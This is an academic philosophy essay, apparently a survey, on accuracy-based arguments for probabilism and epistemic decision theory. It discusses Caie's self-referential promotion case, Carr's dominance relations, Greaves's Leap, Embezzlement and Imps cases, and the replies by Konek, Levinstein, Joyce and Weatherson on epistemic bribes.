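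By Joyce's theorem, (0.25, 0.75) is more accurate than (0.5, 1) in each world, as the table confirms. But if Alice moved from (0.5, 1) to (0.25, 0.75), her boss would promote her, and her loss would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. The two-sum formula for comparing acts splits this change into two parts. Within a fixed state, the move improves her accuracy by 0.125. But it also changes the state from one in which (0.5, 1) has a loss of 0.25 to one in which it has a loss of 1.25, which reduces her accuracy by 1. Her accuracy therefore falls by 0.875 overall, but the dominance argument includes only the 0.125 gain.

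Caie's case is a problem for the dominance rule, not for the theorem, which is a piece of geometry. Joyce's comparison includes the loss of (0.25, 0.75) in the world where P is false, but Alice could never hold those credences in that world. The dominance argument in Arif Ahmed's example about raising an arm has the same flaw, since it relies on payoffs that nobody could receive. Ahmed's case divides causal from evidential decision theorists, but Alice's doesn't, because her credence both influences her boss's decision and is evidence about it. The states are therefore neither causally nor evidentially independent of her options.

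If P were about tomorrow's weather, Alice could hold any credences in either world, and Caie's case would give her no reason to reject Joyce's argument.

### Can incoherence be rational?

Caie argues that if the point of having credences is to be close to the truth, Alice should judge each pair of credences by how accurate it would be if she held it. By that criterion she should have credence 0.5 that she will be promoted and credence 1 that she won't, even though this pair is incoherent.

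His second argument is from self-knowledge. Suppose Alice is coherent and certain of both her boss's policy and her own credences. If her credence in P is below 0.5, she can work out that P is true, so her credence in P should be 1. If it is 0.5 or more, she can work out that P is false, so it should be 0. Either way, her credence differs from the one her knowledge requires, so she can't be coherent if she has this knowledge and uses it.

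Campbell-Moore replies that giving up coherence doesn't remove the conflict with self-knowledge. In a slightly different case, P is true exactly when the agent's credence in P is at most 0.5. The most accurate credence is then 0.5, which makes P true and gives a loss of 0.25. Since P is equivalent to "my credence in P is at most 0.5", an agent who gives equivalent propositions the same credence has a credence of only 0.5 in the latter, even though it is true.

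Caie's criterion has other strange results, which Campbell-Moore derives by changing the proposition:

- If P is true exactly when the credence in it is between −0.25 and 0.5 (not including the endpoints), the best credence is −0.25. P is then false, and the loss is only 0.0625. The criterion gives no reason to keep credences between 0 and 1.
- In Alice's original case, suppose she has credences in P and in some logically equivalent sentence, such as "P or P". She does best with credence 0.5 in P and 0 in the other.
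- With the Brier score, any pair that loses less than 0.5 in one of the two worlds is the best choice in some case, if the language is rich enough to describe that case. Take (0.9, 0.6), which loses 0.37 if P is true. Let P be true if the agent holds exactly that pair or one that would lose more than 0.37 if P were true, and false otherwise. Anyone who tries to improve on (0.9, 0.6) by getting closer to (1, 0) makes P false, and loses more.

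Caie could answer that unusual credences can be the best ones to have in unusual situations. If a billionaire paid people to believe falsehoods, decision theory might recommend false beliefs, and nobody would count that against the theory. This seems a fair reply to the last item on the list but a weaker one to the other two, because accuracy was supposed to explain why credences lie between 0 and 1 and why equivalent sentences should have the same credence. Someone who adopts Caie's criterion has to assume these things separately, as Campbell-Moore points out, or give them up.

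Which credences the criterion favors also depends on how one measures accuracy. In another of Campbell-Moore's cases, P is true if the credence in P is at most 0.5, and also if the credence in P is at most 0.6 and the credence in not-P is at least 0.2. The most accurate pair of credences in P and not-P is either (0.5, 0) or (0.6, 0.2), depending on the measure, and both pairs make P true. Under the Brier score, (0.6, 0.2) is better, with a loss of 0.2 against 0.25. Under the linear score, (0.5, 0) is better, with a loss of 0.5 against 0.6. Requiring a strictly proper measure doesn't remove the disagreement, because the Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, and the logarithmic score favors (0.5, 0), with a loss of 0.69 against 0.73. Joyce's argument avoids this problem because it supports coherence under many different measures.

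Caie proposed changing the betting argument in the same way as the accuracy argument, by considering only the payoffs an agent could receive given her credences. Campbell-Moore develops this proposal and finds that the resulting rule is equivalent to Caie's accuracy criterion with the linear score. So in the case just described, an agent who bets according to her credences should hold (0.5, 0) to limit her losses, but (0.6, 0.2) to be accurate by the Brier score. Campbell-Moore suggests that agents in such cases shouldn't bet according to their credences.

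### Carr's two dominance relations

Carr agrees with Caie that Joyce's argument and ordinary decision theory come apart, but draws the opposite moral. On her diagnosis, what Joyce called dominance was never the relation that decision theorists use. Let c and d be two sets of credences. She distinguishes:

- c N-dominates d if, in every possible world, c is closer to the truth than d. It doesn't matter which of them the agent holds in that world.
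- c C-dominates d if, in every state, the outcome of holding c is more accurate than the outcome of holding d.

In Alice's case, (0.25, 0.75) dominates (0.5, 1) in the nonconsequentialist sense (N-dominance). But (0.5, 1) dominates every other pair in the consequentialist sense (C-dominance), because the boss's policy is fixed and Alice can't get any closer to the truth. Joyce's theorem is about N-dominance and Caie's argument is about C-dominance, so they don't contradict each other.

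The relations also disagree about some coherent credences. In Carr's main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. With credence 1 you will succeed, and with credence 0 you will fail, so both credences are perfectly accurate. A credence of 0.5 never is, so both C-dominate it. But nothing N-dominates 0.5, because it is coherent.

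Carr thinks this example is more revealing than Caie's. Alice must either be incoherent or hold coherent credences that she would revise as soon as she noticed them. Neither option is attractive, and intuitions about her case don't favor either side. But being unsure whether you can do a handstand doesn't seem irrational when the teacher has given you no more reason to expect success than failure. So Carr rejects C-dominance as a rule for credences, along with the idea that being rational means aiming at accurate beliefs.

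Carr thinks coherence is worth keeping, but that N-dominance doesn't yet explain why. We can calculate how far (0.25, 0.75) is from the truth in a world where Alice holds (0.5, 1). But nobody in that world has credences (0.25, 0.75), so if Alice wants her own beliefs to be accurate, it isn't clear why she should care about that distance. Joyce motivated his rule by saying that a rational believer should adjust her opinions to maximize her confidence in truths and minimize her confidence in falsehoods. As Carr says, that supports avoiding C-dominated credences at least as well as it supports Joyce's rule.

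One could defend N-dominance on the grounds that N-dominated credences are further from the truth in every logically possible world, whereas C-dominated credences are worse given what the agent happens to know about bosses or yoga. Carr replies that some dependence between credences and facts is itself a matter of logic. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in rain, and let A be the proposition that they have credence 0.7 in rain. Since A is true, being certain of A must be more accurate than having credence 0.5 in it. Yet certainty doesn't N-dominate credence 0.5, which is closer to the truth in worlds where A is false. N-dominance even permits someone to be certain of a proposition and also certain that they don't believe it.

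A defender could respond by adding a rule against credences that are C-dominated as a matter of logic. Under that rule, nobody could rationally doubt what their own credences are, but Carr thinks people can have good evidence for such doubts. Her example also makes it harder to limit the problem to cases involving odd bosses and self-referential sentences, because anyone with opinions about their own credences has some credences whose accuracy depends on the others.

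### Good to adopt, bad to have?

Joyce answered Caie in a 2013 talk by separating the adoption of credences from the credences themselves. He compared Caie's case to a pill that turns people into one-boxers. Causal decision theorists can recommend taking the pill before Newcomb's predictor acts and still call one-boxing irrational. In the same way, adopting (0.5, 1) may be the best thing for Alice to do, even though the state of mind she ends up in is irrational. (Konek and Levinstein defend a related distinction between acts and states.)

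Carr accepts that this has some plausibility for Alice, but objects that it fails in the handstand case. Being certain of success is coherent, and once you are certain, the belief is bound to be true. You can be criticized only for how you reached that state of mind, because the teacher's information didn't support moving from 0.5 to 1. But if you aim for accuracy, you should make that move. Joyce would therefore have to praise and criticize the same step, instead of praising one thing and criticizing another.

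In the handstand case, accuracy conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for responding to evidence, but not with coherence. Under conditionalization, the new credence in a proposition is the old credence conditional on what one has learned. So despite this objection, a defender of accuracy could still use Joyce's distinction to defend probabilism against Caie's argument, but would need something else to defend conditionalization.

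### Judging from where one stands

Campbell-Moore also rejects Caie's criterion, in a thesis whose chapters on rationality grew out of a 2015 paper. She suggests that agents should assess alternatives from the perspective of the credences they currently have. There are two ways to do this, and with Caie's criterion that makes three standards Alice might use. Suppose that her present credences are (1/3, 2/3), so that she is on course for promotion. With the Brier score, the recommendations are:

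| What Alice looks at | Best credences |
|---|---|
| How accurate each pair would be if she held it | (0.5, 1) |
| The expected accuracy of each pair, weighting the two worlds by her present credences | (1/3, 2/3) |
| How accurate each pair is in the world her present credences produce | (1, 0) |

The middle row is the usual standard in accuracy arguments. Under this standard, with a strictly proper measure, every coherent agent should keep her current credences. Campbell-Moore thinks this is too lenient once agents have credences about their own credences. She describes Sophie, who is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that her own credence in heads is 1. Sophie meets the standard because she is coherent.

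Campbell-Moore therefore prefers the last row for agents who know their own credences. Alice knows that her credence in P is 1/3, so she knows that P is true, which makes (1, 0) the most accurate credences. This recommendation is always coherent. But if Alice follows it, her boss won't promote her and her loss is 2, the worst possible. The best credences from her new position are (0, 1), but adopting them would get her promoted, so the recommendation would switch back to (1, 0) and keep alternating forever.

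Caie would presumably count that against the proposal. Campbell-Moore defends it, following Konek and Levinstein, on the grounds that credences are supposed to fit the world and deserve no credit for making the world fit them. Alice's loss then shows only that she is in a bad position, not that her standard was wrong. Even so, no precise credences look best to her once she has them. To find a stable state, Campbell-Moore drops the assumption that a credence is a single number. For example, a set containing both (1, 0) and (0, 1) might represent Alice's credences. Revising each member produces the other, so the set stays the same.

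The debate has continued. Dethier lists 2018 papers by Caie, Joyce and Richard Pettigrew among the objections to Joyce's argument and defenses of it. Catrin Campbell-Moore's University of Bristol page lists a 2019–2022 research project on "Undermining Beliefs and Imprecise Probabilities" and an April 2026 chapter on "undermining scenarios".

In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) recommends suspending judgment about what she calls the Probabilistic Liar, a case in which an agent's credence in a proposition can be evidence about whether it is true. This drops the assumption, shared by Joyce's and Caie's arguments, that the agent has a precise credence in P. It also makes the accuracy of the recommended attitude harder to measure. Philosophers who study all-or-nothing belief can score suspended judgment as 0, between a positive score for a true belief and a negative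 score for a false one. The Brier score requires a numerical credence, and 0.5 can't stand in for suspended judgment, because in Alice's case a credence of 0.5 would ensure that she isn't promoted.

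## What should one believe when believing changes the odds?

In Caie's 2013 argument, Alice did best with incoherent credences. In *Epistemic Decision Theory*, published the same year, Hilary Greaves asked a wider question: if accuracy is what makes a credence good, which credence should someone hold when holding it affects the facts or is evidence about them? Her cases raise problems even for people whose credences are coherent.

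Epistemic decision theory ranks credences by their accuracy, using a rule borrowed from practical decision theory. It does not require that people can choose their credences at will. Carr explains that the term epistemic "acts" is meant to highlight the analogy with practical decisions, and that the theory can be used to evaluate believers without telling them what to believe.

Let c be the agent's present credences, d the credences she might adopt, and B(d, S) the Brier score of d in state S, added up over the propositions in question. The three rules are:

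- Savage-style: add up c(S) · B(d, S) over the states.
- Evidential: add up c(S|adopt d) · B(d, S).
- Causal: add up c(S‖adopt d) · B(d, S).

These are Savage's formula, V and U with accuracy as the utility. They differ only in the weights they put on the states.

### Promotion and Leap

In Greaves's version of Alice's story, the more confident Alice is that she will be promoted, the less likely her boss is to promote her. If her credence is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. In the second case, Leap, confidence helps instead. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and if he has credence x that he will clear it, his chance of clearing it is x.

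As in Caie's version, Alice's credence is both an influence on her boss and evidence about him, so her probability of promotion is 1 − x on either kind of supposition. The evidential and causal theories therefore use the same weights and give the same expected score:

Promotion: E(x) = −(1 − x)(1 − x)² − x · x² = −1 + 3x − 3x²

Leap: E(x) = −x(1 − x)² − (1 − x)x² = −x(1 − x)

The slope in Promotion is 3 − 6x, so the score has a single peak at 1/2. In Leap the score is lowest at 1/2 and highest at 0 and 1.

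| Credence | Expected score in Promotion | Expected score in Leap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0 |

So under both theories, Alice should have a credence of 1/2, and Bob should have a credence of either 0 or 1. The graded boss also removes the advantage of incoherence. Even if Alice may separately choose her credence that she won't be promoted, the best pair is still (0.5, 0.5).

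The formula for Leap is the expected Brier score of an honest forecaster. Bob can raise this score by becoming certain, which makes his jump perfectly predictable, whereas a weather forecaster can't make the weather more predictable. Accuracy gives Bob no reason to prefer being certain that he will land safely over being certain that he will fall. But he has a strong practical reason to prefer being certain that he will land safely, and this can easily bias intuitions about the case.

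A causal theorist can also reach the verdict on Leap by dominance, as Carr does for her handstand example, which has the same structure. If the only options are credences of 0, 0.5 and 1, there are two possible states. In one, an attempt made with credence 0.5 would succeed, and in the other it would fail. Credences of 0 and 1 are perfectly accurate in both states, so each dominates 0.5, which is perfectly accurate in neither.

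### Embezzlement

The evidential and causal theories disagree about a third case, a Newcomb problem for beliefs. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague has had access to n files, each of which contains evidence for one claim, and he predicts Charlie's beliefs very well. If he foresaw that she would have credence x in his guilt, there was a chance x that he scrambled the files. Claims in intact files are true, while a claim in a scrambled file is as likely to be false as true. Charlie can't tell whether the files were scrambled, and she needs a credence in her colleague's guilt and in each of the n claims.

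Suppose for simplicity that the colleague always predicts correctly. On the evidential calculation, if Charlie believes the colleague is guilty, the files are scrambled. She then does best with credence 1/2 in each claim, losing 1/4 of a point per claim whether it is true or false, or n/4 in total for n files. If she gives his guilt credence 0, the files are intact and she can be certain and correct about every claim, so she loses only the one point for being wrong about his guilt. With ten files, for example, she loses 2.5 points if she believes he is guilty and 1 if she denies it. So whenever there are more than four files, on the evidential theory she should deny something she has conclusive evidence for.

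Half-believing doesn't help. If Charlie has credence x in guilt, each claim has probability 1 − x/2, and that is also the best credence to have in it. Her expected loss is then

(1 − x)² + n · (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + (n − 4)/4 · x(2 − x).

x(2 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the loss is smallest at x = 0 if n is above 4 and at x = 1 if n is below 4. If n is 4, every x gives the same loss. An imperfect predictor raises this threshold. If the predictor correctly foresees with probability r whether Charlie will fully believe or fully deny his guilt, denial scores better when n exceeds 4/(2r − 1), which is 5 for r = 0.9.

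The exact advice depends on the Brier score, which gives a one-point penalty for total confidence in a falsehood. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty, so under that score the evidential theory never recommends credence 0 in guilt. But with ten files and a perfect predictor, it recommends a credence of about 0.06, which fits the evidence hardly better than 0 does.

Any scrambling has already happened, so nothing Charlie now believes can change what is in the files. The causal theory therefore holds fixed her credence s that scrambling occurred, whatever credences she considers adopting. One part of her expected loss is for guilt, and it is zero if she is certain of guilt. The other part is for the claims, and it depends only on s and her credences in the claims. Denying guilt adds a point to the first part without reducing the second, so the causal theory recommends credence 1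 in guilt, however many files there are.

This is a dominance argument. If two sets of credences agree about the claims, but one has credence 1 in guilt and the other has credence 0, the first scores exactly one point better whether the files are scrambled or intact. An evidential decision theorist accepts this but adds the second term of the two-sum formula, because the files are more likely to be scrambled if Charlie believes in his guilt. If she is certain of all ten claims, that term lowers her score by five points, since on average half of the claims in scrambled files are false. Lowering her credences in the claims to 1/2 recovers only half of that loss.

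The argument that one-boxers end up richer also has a counterpart here, and the same reply applies. Charlies who deny their colleague's guilt have more accurate beliefs on average than Charlies who accept it, but each denier would have been one point better off accepting it. Many people side with the one-boxers in the practical problem despite this reply. Siding with the deniers is much harder, because Charlie would have to deny something her evidence establishes on the grounds that people who deny it tend to have been left with better files.

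Causal advice about the claims is less settled. If Charlie begins with s = 0.5, she should have credence 0.75 in each claim. Once she believes in her colleague's guilt, she has evidence that he scrambled the files, so s goes to 1 and the recommended credence falls to 1/2. (Greaves also considers deliberational theories, which look for credences that survive this kind of reconsideration, and tests them on a case called Arrogance.)

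| Case | Savage-style, with truth values as states | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Keep any coherent starting credence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | Keep any coherent starting credence | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Embezzlement | Keep any coherent starting credences | Deny guilt if n > 4 | Believe in guilt |

The causal theory doesn't recommend accepting one false belief to gain many true ones in Embezzlement, but only because Charlie's belief comes too late to affect the files. It does recommend this trade in Greaves's Imps case, where a false belief would bring about the other truths.

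### Why the Savage-style theory approves of everyone

The verdicts in the first column follow from strict propriety. If the only states are whether Bob clears the chasm or falls, the Savage-style theory weights them by his present credence, whichever new credence he is considering. If his present credence is 0.7, his expected score is −0.21 for staying at 0.7 and −0.30 for moving to 1, the same as for someone forecasting rain. So he should keep his present credence, whatever it is.

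The figure of −0.30 comes from giving probability 0.3 to an outcome in which Bob is certain of success and falls, which can't happen in Leap. The theory is wrong about Alice in a similar way. If Charlie began with credence 0 in her colleague's guilt, then according to the theory, she should keep that credence too.

The states can instead specify how the chances depend on credences. Bob knows this dependence, so the only possible state is that, for every x, his chance of success would be x if he had credence x. Each option then has one outcome, consisting of a chance of success and a credence, and we can value that outcome at its expected Brier score. Moving to 1 now has a value of 0, and staying at 0.7 has a value of −0.21. Savage's formula is now the causal theory, and it recommends a credence of 0 or 1 for Bob and 1/2 for Alice. For Charlie, the states are that the files are scrambled whatever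 she believes and that they are intact whatever she believes, so the formula recommends believing that her colleague is guilty.

Greaves objects that a theory is incomplete if its advice depends on which list of states is used, and that a theory requiring the best score under every list would be inconsistent. One way to complete the first kind of theory is to specify the right list, as the causal theory does.

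Konek and Levinstein make two replies to Greaves. First, they say that the verdicts of every plausible epistemic decision theory depend on which states are listed. Someone who is certain of X and unsure of Y has the highest possible expected accuracy if only X and its negation count, but not if only Y and its negation do. This seems to miss Greaves's point, because the example changes which credences are scored, whereas her complaint is about the same credence scored against different states. Their second reply is better. They argue that complete possible worlds are the right states, because we should care about the accuracy of a person's credences as a whole, and only complete worlds determine that. But this leaves open whether to weight the worlds by the agent's present credences or by the credences she would have on some supposition.

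The causal theory also requires the agent to have opinions about how accuracy depends on her credences. Bob knows exactly how his chances depend on his confidence, but according to Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, people often can't even entertain some of the ways in which the accuracy of a credence might depend on their adopting it. Unless such a person is certain that one of the possibilities she can entertain is the actual one, that credence has no causal expected accuracy. Caie argues that in a large class of such cases, the causal approach implies that every credence is permissible, or that none is, or that none can be assessed, even where some credences are intuitively reasonable and others aren't. He considers this more damaging than the odd verdicts about self-affecting beliefs, which might turn out to be surprising discoveries about rationality. A Savage-style theory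 whose states are truth values doesn't require opinions about dependence, which partly makes up for its being so permissive.

### Fitting the world and changing it

Konek and Levinstein use the causal theory to evaluate the act of adopting a credence, and Savage's unconditional weights to evaluate the state of having it. They justify this with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, he has made the mistake, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the detective has. They compare acts to the shopping and credences to the detective's record, which should match what the man buys and gets no credit for influencing it.

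On its own, this would bring back the permissive column of the table. So Konek and Levinstein add that someone who knows the chances should use them, instead of her own credences, to estimate accuracy when the two differ. Suppose Alice knows that her credence in her promotion is 0.2 and that her chance of promotion is 0.8. She should then regard 0.8 as more accurate than her own credence. On their account, anyone who ought to prefer another state to her own is epistemically irrational. Only a credence of 1/2 passes this test in Promotion, while every credence passes in Leap.

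The account doesn't tell Alice how to get to 1/2. From 0.2, she most prefers 0.8, but if she moved there, her chance would drop to 0.2 and she would prefer to be back where she started. Konek and Levinstein accept this because they think epistemic rationality is about where to be, not what to do. They also accept that the all-or-nothing boss of the previous section leaves Alice irrational whatever precise credence she has. They compare her with Betsy, who must press one of two buttons whose payouts depend on her preferences. If she prefers one button, it pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, the first pays $10 and the second pays nothing. Whatever her attitude, she can see that it is the wrong one. So practical decision theory has the same kind of dilemma, although someone who thinks rationality must always be achievable could object to both.

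### May Bob be unsure?

In the passage that Konek and Levinstein quote, Greaves describes two conflicting considerations in Leap. Bob's credence is sure to match the truth perfectly if it is 0 or 1, and sure not to otherwise. But any credence Bob has will be the right one given the chances at the time. Carr attributes to Greaves the view that only the extremes are permitted, but the quoted passage ends with a question.

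Carr herself thinks the evidence can support a middling credence, partly because people can have good evidence that they are the kind of person who will be unsure in this sort of situation. That evidence might come from observing themselves or from a neuroscientist who has scanned their brain. If Bob knows he will be unsure, he has no way of telling whether he will clear the chasm. A rule requiring certainty would make him ignore ordinary, reliable sources of evidence.

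Carr also finds it strange that one body of evidence could support complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between. This pattern is ordinary in practical decisions, where a driver can have good reason to take either of two roads and no reason to drive across the field between them. It is odd only if a recommended credence is supposed to express how strongly the evidence supports the proposition. Anyone who thinks credences should do this has to reject the causal and evidential verdicts on Leap. Those who treat credences purely as means to accuracy can accept the verdicts, but then have to explain why following the evidence matters when it isn't the best means to accuracy.

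Carr describes an example of Selim Berker's that makes this harder. A patient has an illness from which 80 per cent of people don't recover, but she will recover if she believes that she will. The belief would be true, yet given the statistics, she still doesn't seem required to hold it. One could try to defend the appeal to accuracy by requiring any rational person to already have an extreme credence in success, conditional on learning that confidence determines the chances. Conditionalization would then never lead to 0.5. But people would count as irrational for being undecided about something on which they have had no evidence either way.

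Another option is to grade credences by their closeness to the chances instead of to the truth. By this standard, every credence is perfect in Leap and only 1/2 is perfect in Promotion, which matches most people's intuitions about both cases. Carr objects that this is too permissive, because it would let Bob move from 0.5 to 1 without new evidence. She also constructs a case in which a credence of 0.79 makes the chance 0.79, while any other credence makes the chance differ from it by 0.5. Closeness to the chances would require a credence of 0.79, but the evidence does not seem to support the proposition to that degree.

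Konek and Levinstein's test has the same result in Carr's case, because 0.79 is the only credence an agent could have without preferring another. They could reply that the number looks arbitrary only from outside, and that someone with any other credence knows it is off by 0.5. That is also why 1/2 is supposed to be right for Alice. The issue is harder to see in Promotion because the set-up is symmetrical, so 1/2 is both the natural credence for someone with no reason to favor either result and the only one that matches the chance. It also has the highest expected score, but the matching credence and the highest-scoring one coincide only for some chance functions. If Alice's chance were 1 − x/2 instead of 1 − x, the only matching credence would be 2/3, but 5/8 would have the best expected Brier score.

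## Should one accept one false belief to gain many true ones?

Under the causal theory, Charlie could believe in her colleague's guilt because he had decided what to do with the files before she formed her belief. In Greaves's Imps case, the belief comes first. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. They will all come out if x is 0, and each will have a chance of 1/2 of coming out if x is 1.

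Emily needs credences in eleven propositions. The first, C₀, is that there is a child in front of her. Each of the others, C₁ to C₁₀, is that a particular summerhouse child will be outside in a minute.

### The bribe

Whatever x is, Emily's best credence in each of the other ten propositions is its chance, 1 − x/2. Her expected loss under a summed Brier score is then

(1 − x)² + 10 · (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 3x²/2.

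As in Charlie's case with ten files, expected inaccuracy rises steadily from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1, so Emily does best to deny that the child is there. Philosophers call this kind of offer an epistemic bribe.

Changing the accuracy measure doesn't get rid of the problem. Konek and Levinstein note that, for any measure, one can construct a case in which taking the bribe leads to the most accuracy.

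The causal theory rules out the trade in Charlie's case but not in Emily's, because the children react to what Emily believes. If she adopted credence x, each child would have a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out. Subjunctive and indicative supposition therefore give the same weights, and both theories recommend credence 0.

A causal decision theorist should use states that Emily can't influence, such as how each child's die would land if the children rolled. However the dice would land, Emily loses 1 point if she takes the bribe and 2.5 points if she believes her eyes and has credence 1/2 in each of the other propositions. So the bribe dominates the credences that fit her evidence. The dominance argument against the bribe instead uses the truth values of the eleven propositions as states. Given that the child is there, and with her ten other credences fixed, credence 1 in C₀ scores one point better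 than credence 0, whichever other children come out. But those states depend on her credence in C₀, so the argument has the same flaw as the driver's argument for not paying the hooligan.

Greaves admits to feeling torn about the case, since Emily has conclusive evidence for C₀ but would be more accurate overall if she ignored it. She concludes that a theory on which rationality consists in the pursuit of accuracy can't capture the ordinary notion of epistemic rationality. Such a theory is often called epistemic consequentialism. In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) define it as the view that someone who knows that a change in their overall beliefs would make those beliefs more accurate should make the change if they can. They add that Imps is the only one of Greaves's five cases that is a problem for every form of consequentialism she discusses.

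### What makes a credence good

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves has run together the evaluation of acts of adopting credences with the evaluation of credal states. They derive both from a single rule, which is to prefer whatever you estimate to be more valuable. Acts and credal states get different rankings because different things make them valuable. At a possible world w,

value of an act A = [c(w‖A)/c(w)] · u(w)

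value of a credal state p = −I(p, w),

where I(p, w) is the inaccuracy of p at w, measured here by the Brier loss. The fraction in the first line represents how much doing A would help to bring w about. In one of their examples, you are deciding whether to shoot at a despot. A world in which he dies has utility 10 and credence 0.3, and its credence would be 0.4 if you were to fire. The value of firing at that world is therefore (0.4/0.3) × 10, or about 13.3.

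The second line of argument has no such fraction. Even if God's belief that there is light causes the light, Konek and Levinstein count the belief as valuable only because it is true.

To estimate the value of an option, the agent weights its value at each world by c(w) and adds up. For acts, c(w) cancels out:

estimated value of an act A = Σ c(w‖A) · u(w)

estimated value of a credal state p = −Σ c(w) · I(p, w).

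The first is causal expected utility, and the second is expected accuracy with Savage's unconditional weights.

If accuracy is all that Emily wants, the formula for acts reproduces the calculation above, and she should prefer the act of adopting credence 0 in C₀. The formula for states gives a different ranking. Suppose she has believed her eyes and has credence 1 in C₀ and 1/2 in each of the others. These credences match the chances, so by strict propriety every other credal state has a higher expected loss, and she prefers her own. She knows that she would have lost less by adopting credence 0 in C₀, but on this view that fact concerns what she could have brought about and doesn't count against her credences.

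Now suppose she has taken the bribe. She can see the child in front of her and knows that the other ten will come out. So she knows that credence 1 in all eleven propositions has a loss of 0, while her own credences have a loss of 1. She ought to prefer those credences to her own, so on their account she is epistemically irrational. But she can't lower her expected loss by adopting them, because each summerhouse child would then come out with chance 1/2, and her expected loss would be 5.

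The formula for states doesn't by itself rule out credence 0 in C₀, because an Emily with that credence would judge her own credences perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein rule it out with an extra requirement that she defer to the chances she knows. They defend this requirement by arguing that the corrected estimates have higher expected accuracy under every chance function compatible with her evidence. They concede that the requirement isn't fully general. In a variant of Imps, the children could reward Emily for having false credences about the chances themselves, and the requirement would then give the wrong answer. So Emily's reason for refusing the bribe seems to come more from her evidence than from the idea that credences should be accurate.

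One could also object that the theory's recommendations to Emily are incompatible, since she can't perform the act of adopting credence 0 and also be in a state with credence 1. Konek and Levinstein answer that the recommendation about acts is practical advice for someone who wants accuracy. Reading your sister's diary might make your beliefs more accurate, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you leave it closed. They add a version of Imps in which Emily has two mental switches that both give her credence 0, but the children are certain to come out only if she uses the first. "Adopting credence 0" then has no single expected accuracy, so the theory has to rank the switches, and flipping a switch seems much more like an ordinary act than a belief.

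A more serious objection, which they trace to Carr, is that accuracy was supposed to explain why anyone should obey the rules of rationality, yet in Imps their account requires credences that Emily is certain are less accurate than others she could have adopted. They compare Emily with someone choosing a birthday present for his partner. He could guarantee that she wants the present by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. Finding out what she wants is less reliable, but it is the right way to match the present to her desires.

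I think the analogy is good within limits, but accepting it means conceding much of Greaves's point. Someone who cares about matching in the right way no longer cares only about how accurate they end up. Konek and Levinstein still call their view consequentialist, because what is good about credences determines which ones are rational, while Caie calls it distinctively non-consequentialist. Either way, it replaces the view Greaves attacked, that people should have the credences whose adoption would produce the most accuracy.

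### The falsehoods that come with the bribe

Joyce and Weatherson instead dispute the arithmetic. If Emily takes the bribe and is coherent, she gives credence 0 to every conjunction that includes C₀, such as "C₀ and C₁". Many of these conjunctions are now true, but a score for only eleven propositions leaves them out. It also leaves out some improvements. For example, her credence in "C₁ and C₂", which is also true, rises from 1/4 to 1. To see which effect is larger, one has to score her credences in all the propositions, including the conjunctions.

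Eleven propositions can be true or false in 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, each a complete description of which children are outside. Every proposition about the children is equivalent to a disjunction of some of these descriptions, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions in all. Joyce and Weatherson prove that, for coherent credences, the average Brier loss over all these propositions is a quarter of the total loss over the complete descriptions, so there is no need to score each proposition separately.

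If Emily believes her eyes, she has credence 1/1,024 in each of the 1,024 descriptions on which the child is in front of her, and 0 in the rest. One of the 1,024 is true, so her total loss over the descriptions is

(1,023/1,024)² + 1,023 · (1/1,024)² = 1,023/1,024 ≈ 0.999.

If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a false description, on which there is no child in front of her and the other ten are outside. She loses one point for that and another for having credence 0 in the true description, on which all eleven are outside.

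| Propositions scored | Loss if she believes her eyes | Loss if she takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ to C₁₀ (total) | 2.5 | 1 |
| The 2,048 complete descriptions (total) | 0.999 | 2 |
| Every proposition about the children (average) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An average loss of 0.5, the highest a coherent person can have, means that Emily is perfectly right about half of all propositions about the children and perfectly wrong about the other half. Adding more children doesn't make accepting the bribe better than refusing it. With n children in the summerhouse, refusing gives a loss of 1 − 1/2ⁿ over the complete descriptions, which is always below 1, while accepting always gives a loss of 2.

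Joyce and Weatherson extend the result to other proper scores, provided that moving a credence towards the truth improves its score, that a proposition and its negation get the same score, and that it makes no difference which proposition is being scored.

They also give an everyday reason for counting broadly. Ankita expects one storm this week, with a 75 per cent chance of it on Wednesday and a 25 per cent chance on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday. If one scores each day separately, Ankita loses 0.75² on both Wednesday and Thursday, or 1.125 in total, and Bojan loses only 1, even though only Ankita was right that there would be a storm. If one scores complete descriptions of the week instead, Ankita still loses 1.125 but Bojan loses 2.

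This reply shows that Emily shouldn't take the whole bribe, but taking part of it can still lower her expected loss. Suppose she has credence x in C₀, matches her other ten credences to the chances, and treats all eleven propositions as independent. Her expected loss over the complete descriptions is then 1 + z¹⁰(4z − 3), where z = 1 − x + x²/2. This is 0.999 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 0, as before, but its minimum is about 0.994, when x is about 0.4. The gain is tiny, yet a causal theorist who accepts Joyce and Weatherson's way of scoring still has to advise Emily to doubt that the child she can see is there.

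Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that their general theorem covers only people who go from being confident of a truth to being certain of a maximally specific falsehood. In their example, someone has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, both equal to the chances. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the second becomes certain to be true, and she can be certain of it. Taking this bribe would make her more accurate even if one counts every proposition. They give no full answer, but they doubt that it is possible to accept such a bribe, and they find it less obvious that she ought to refuse.

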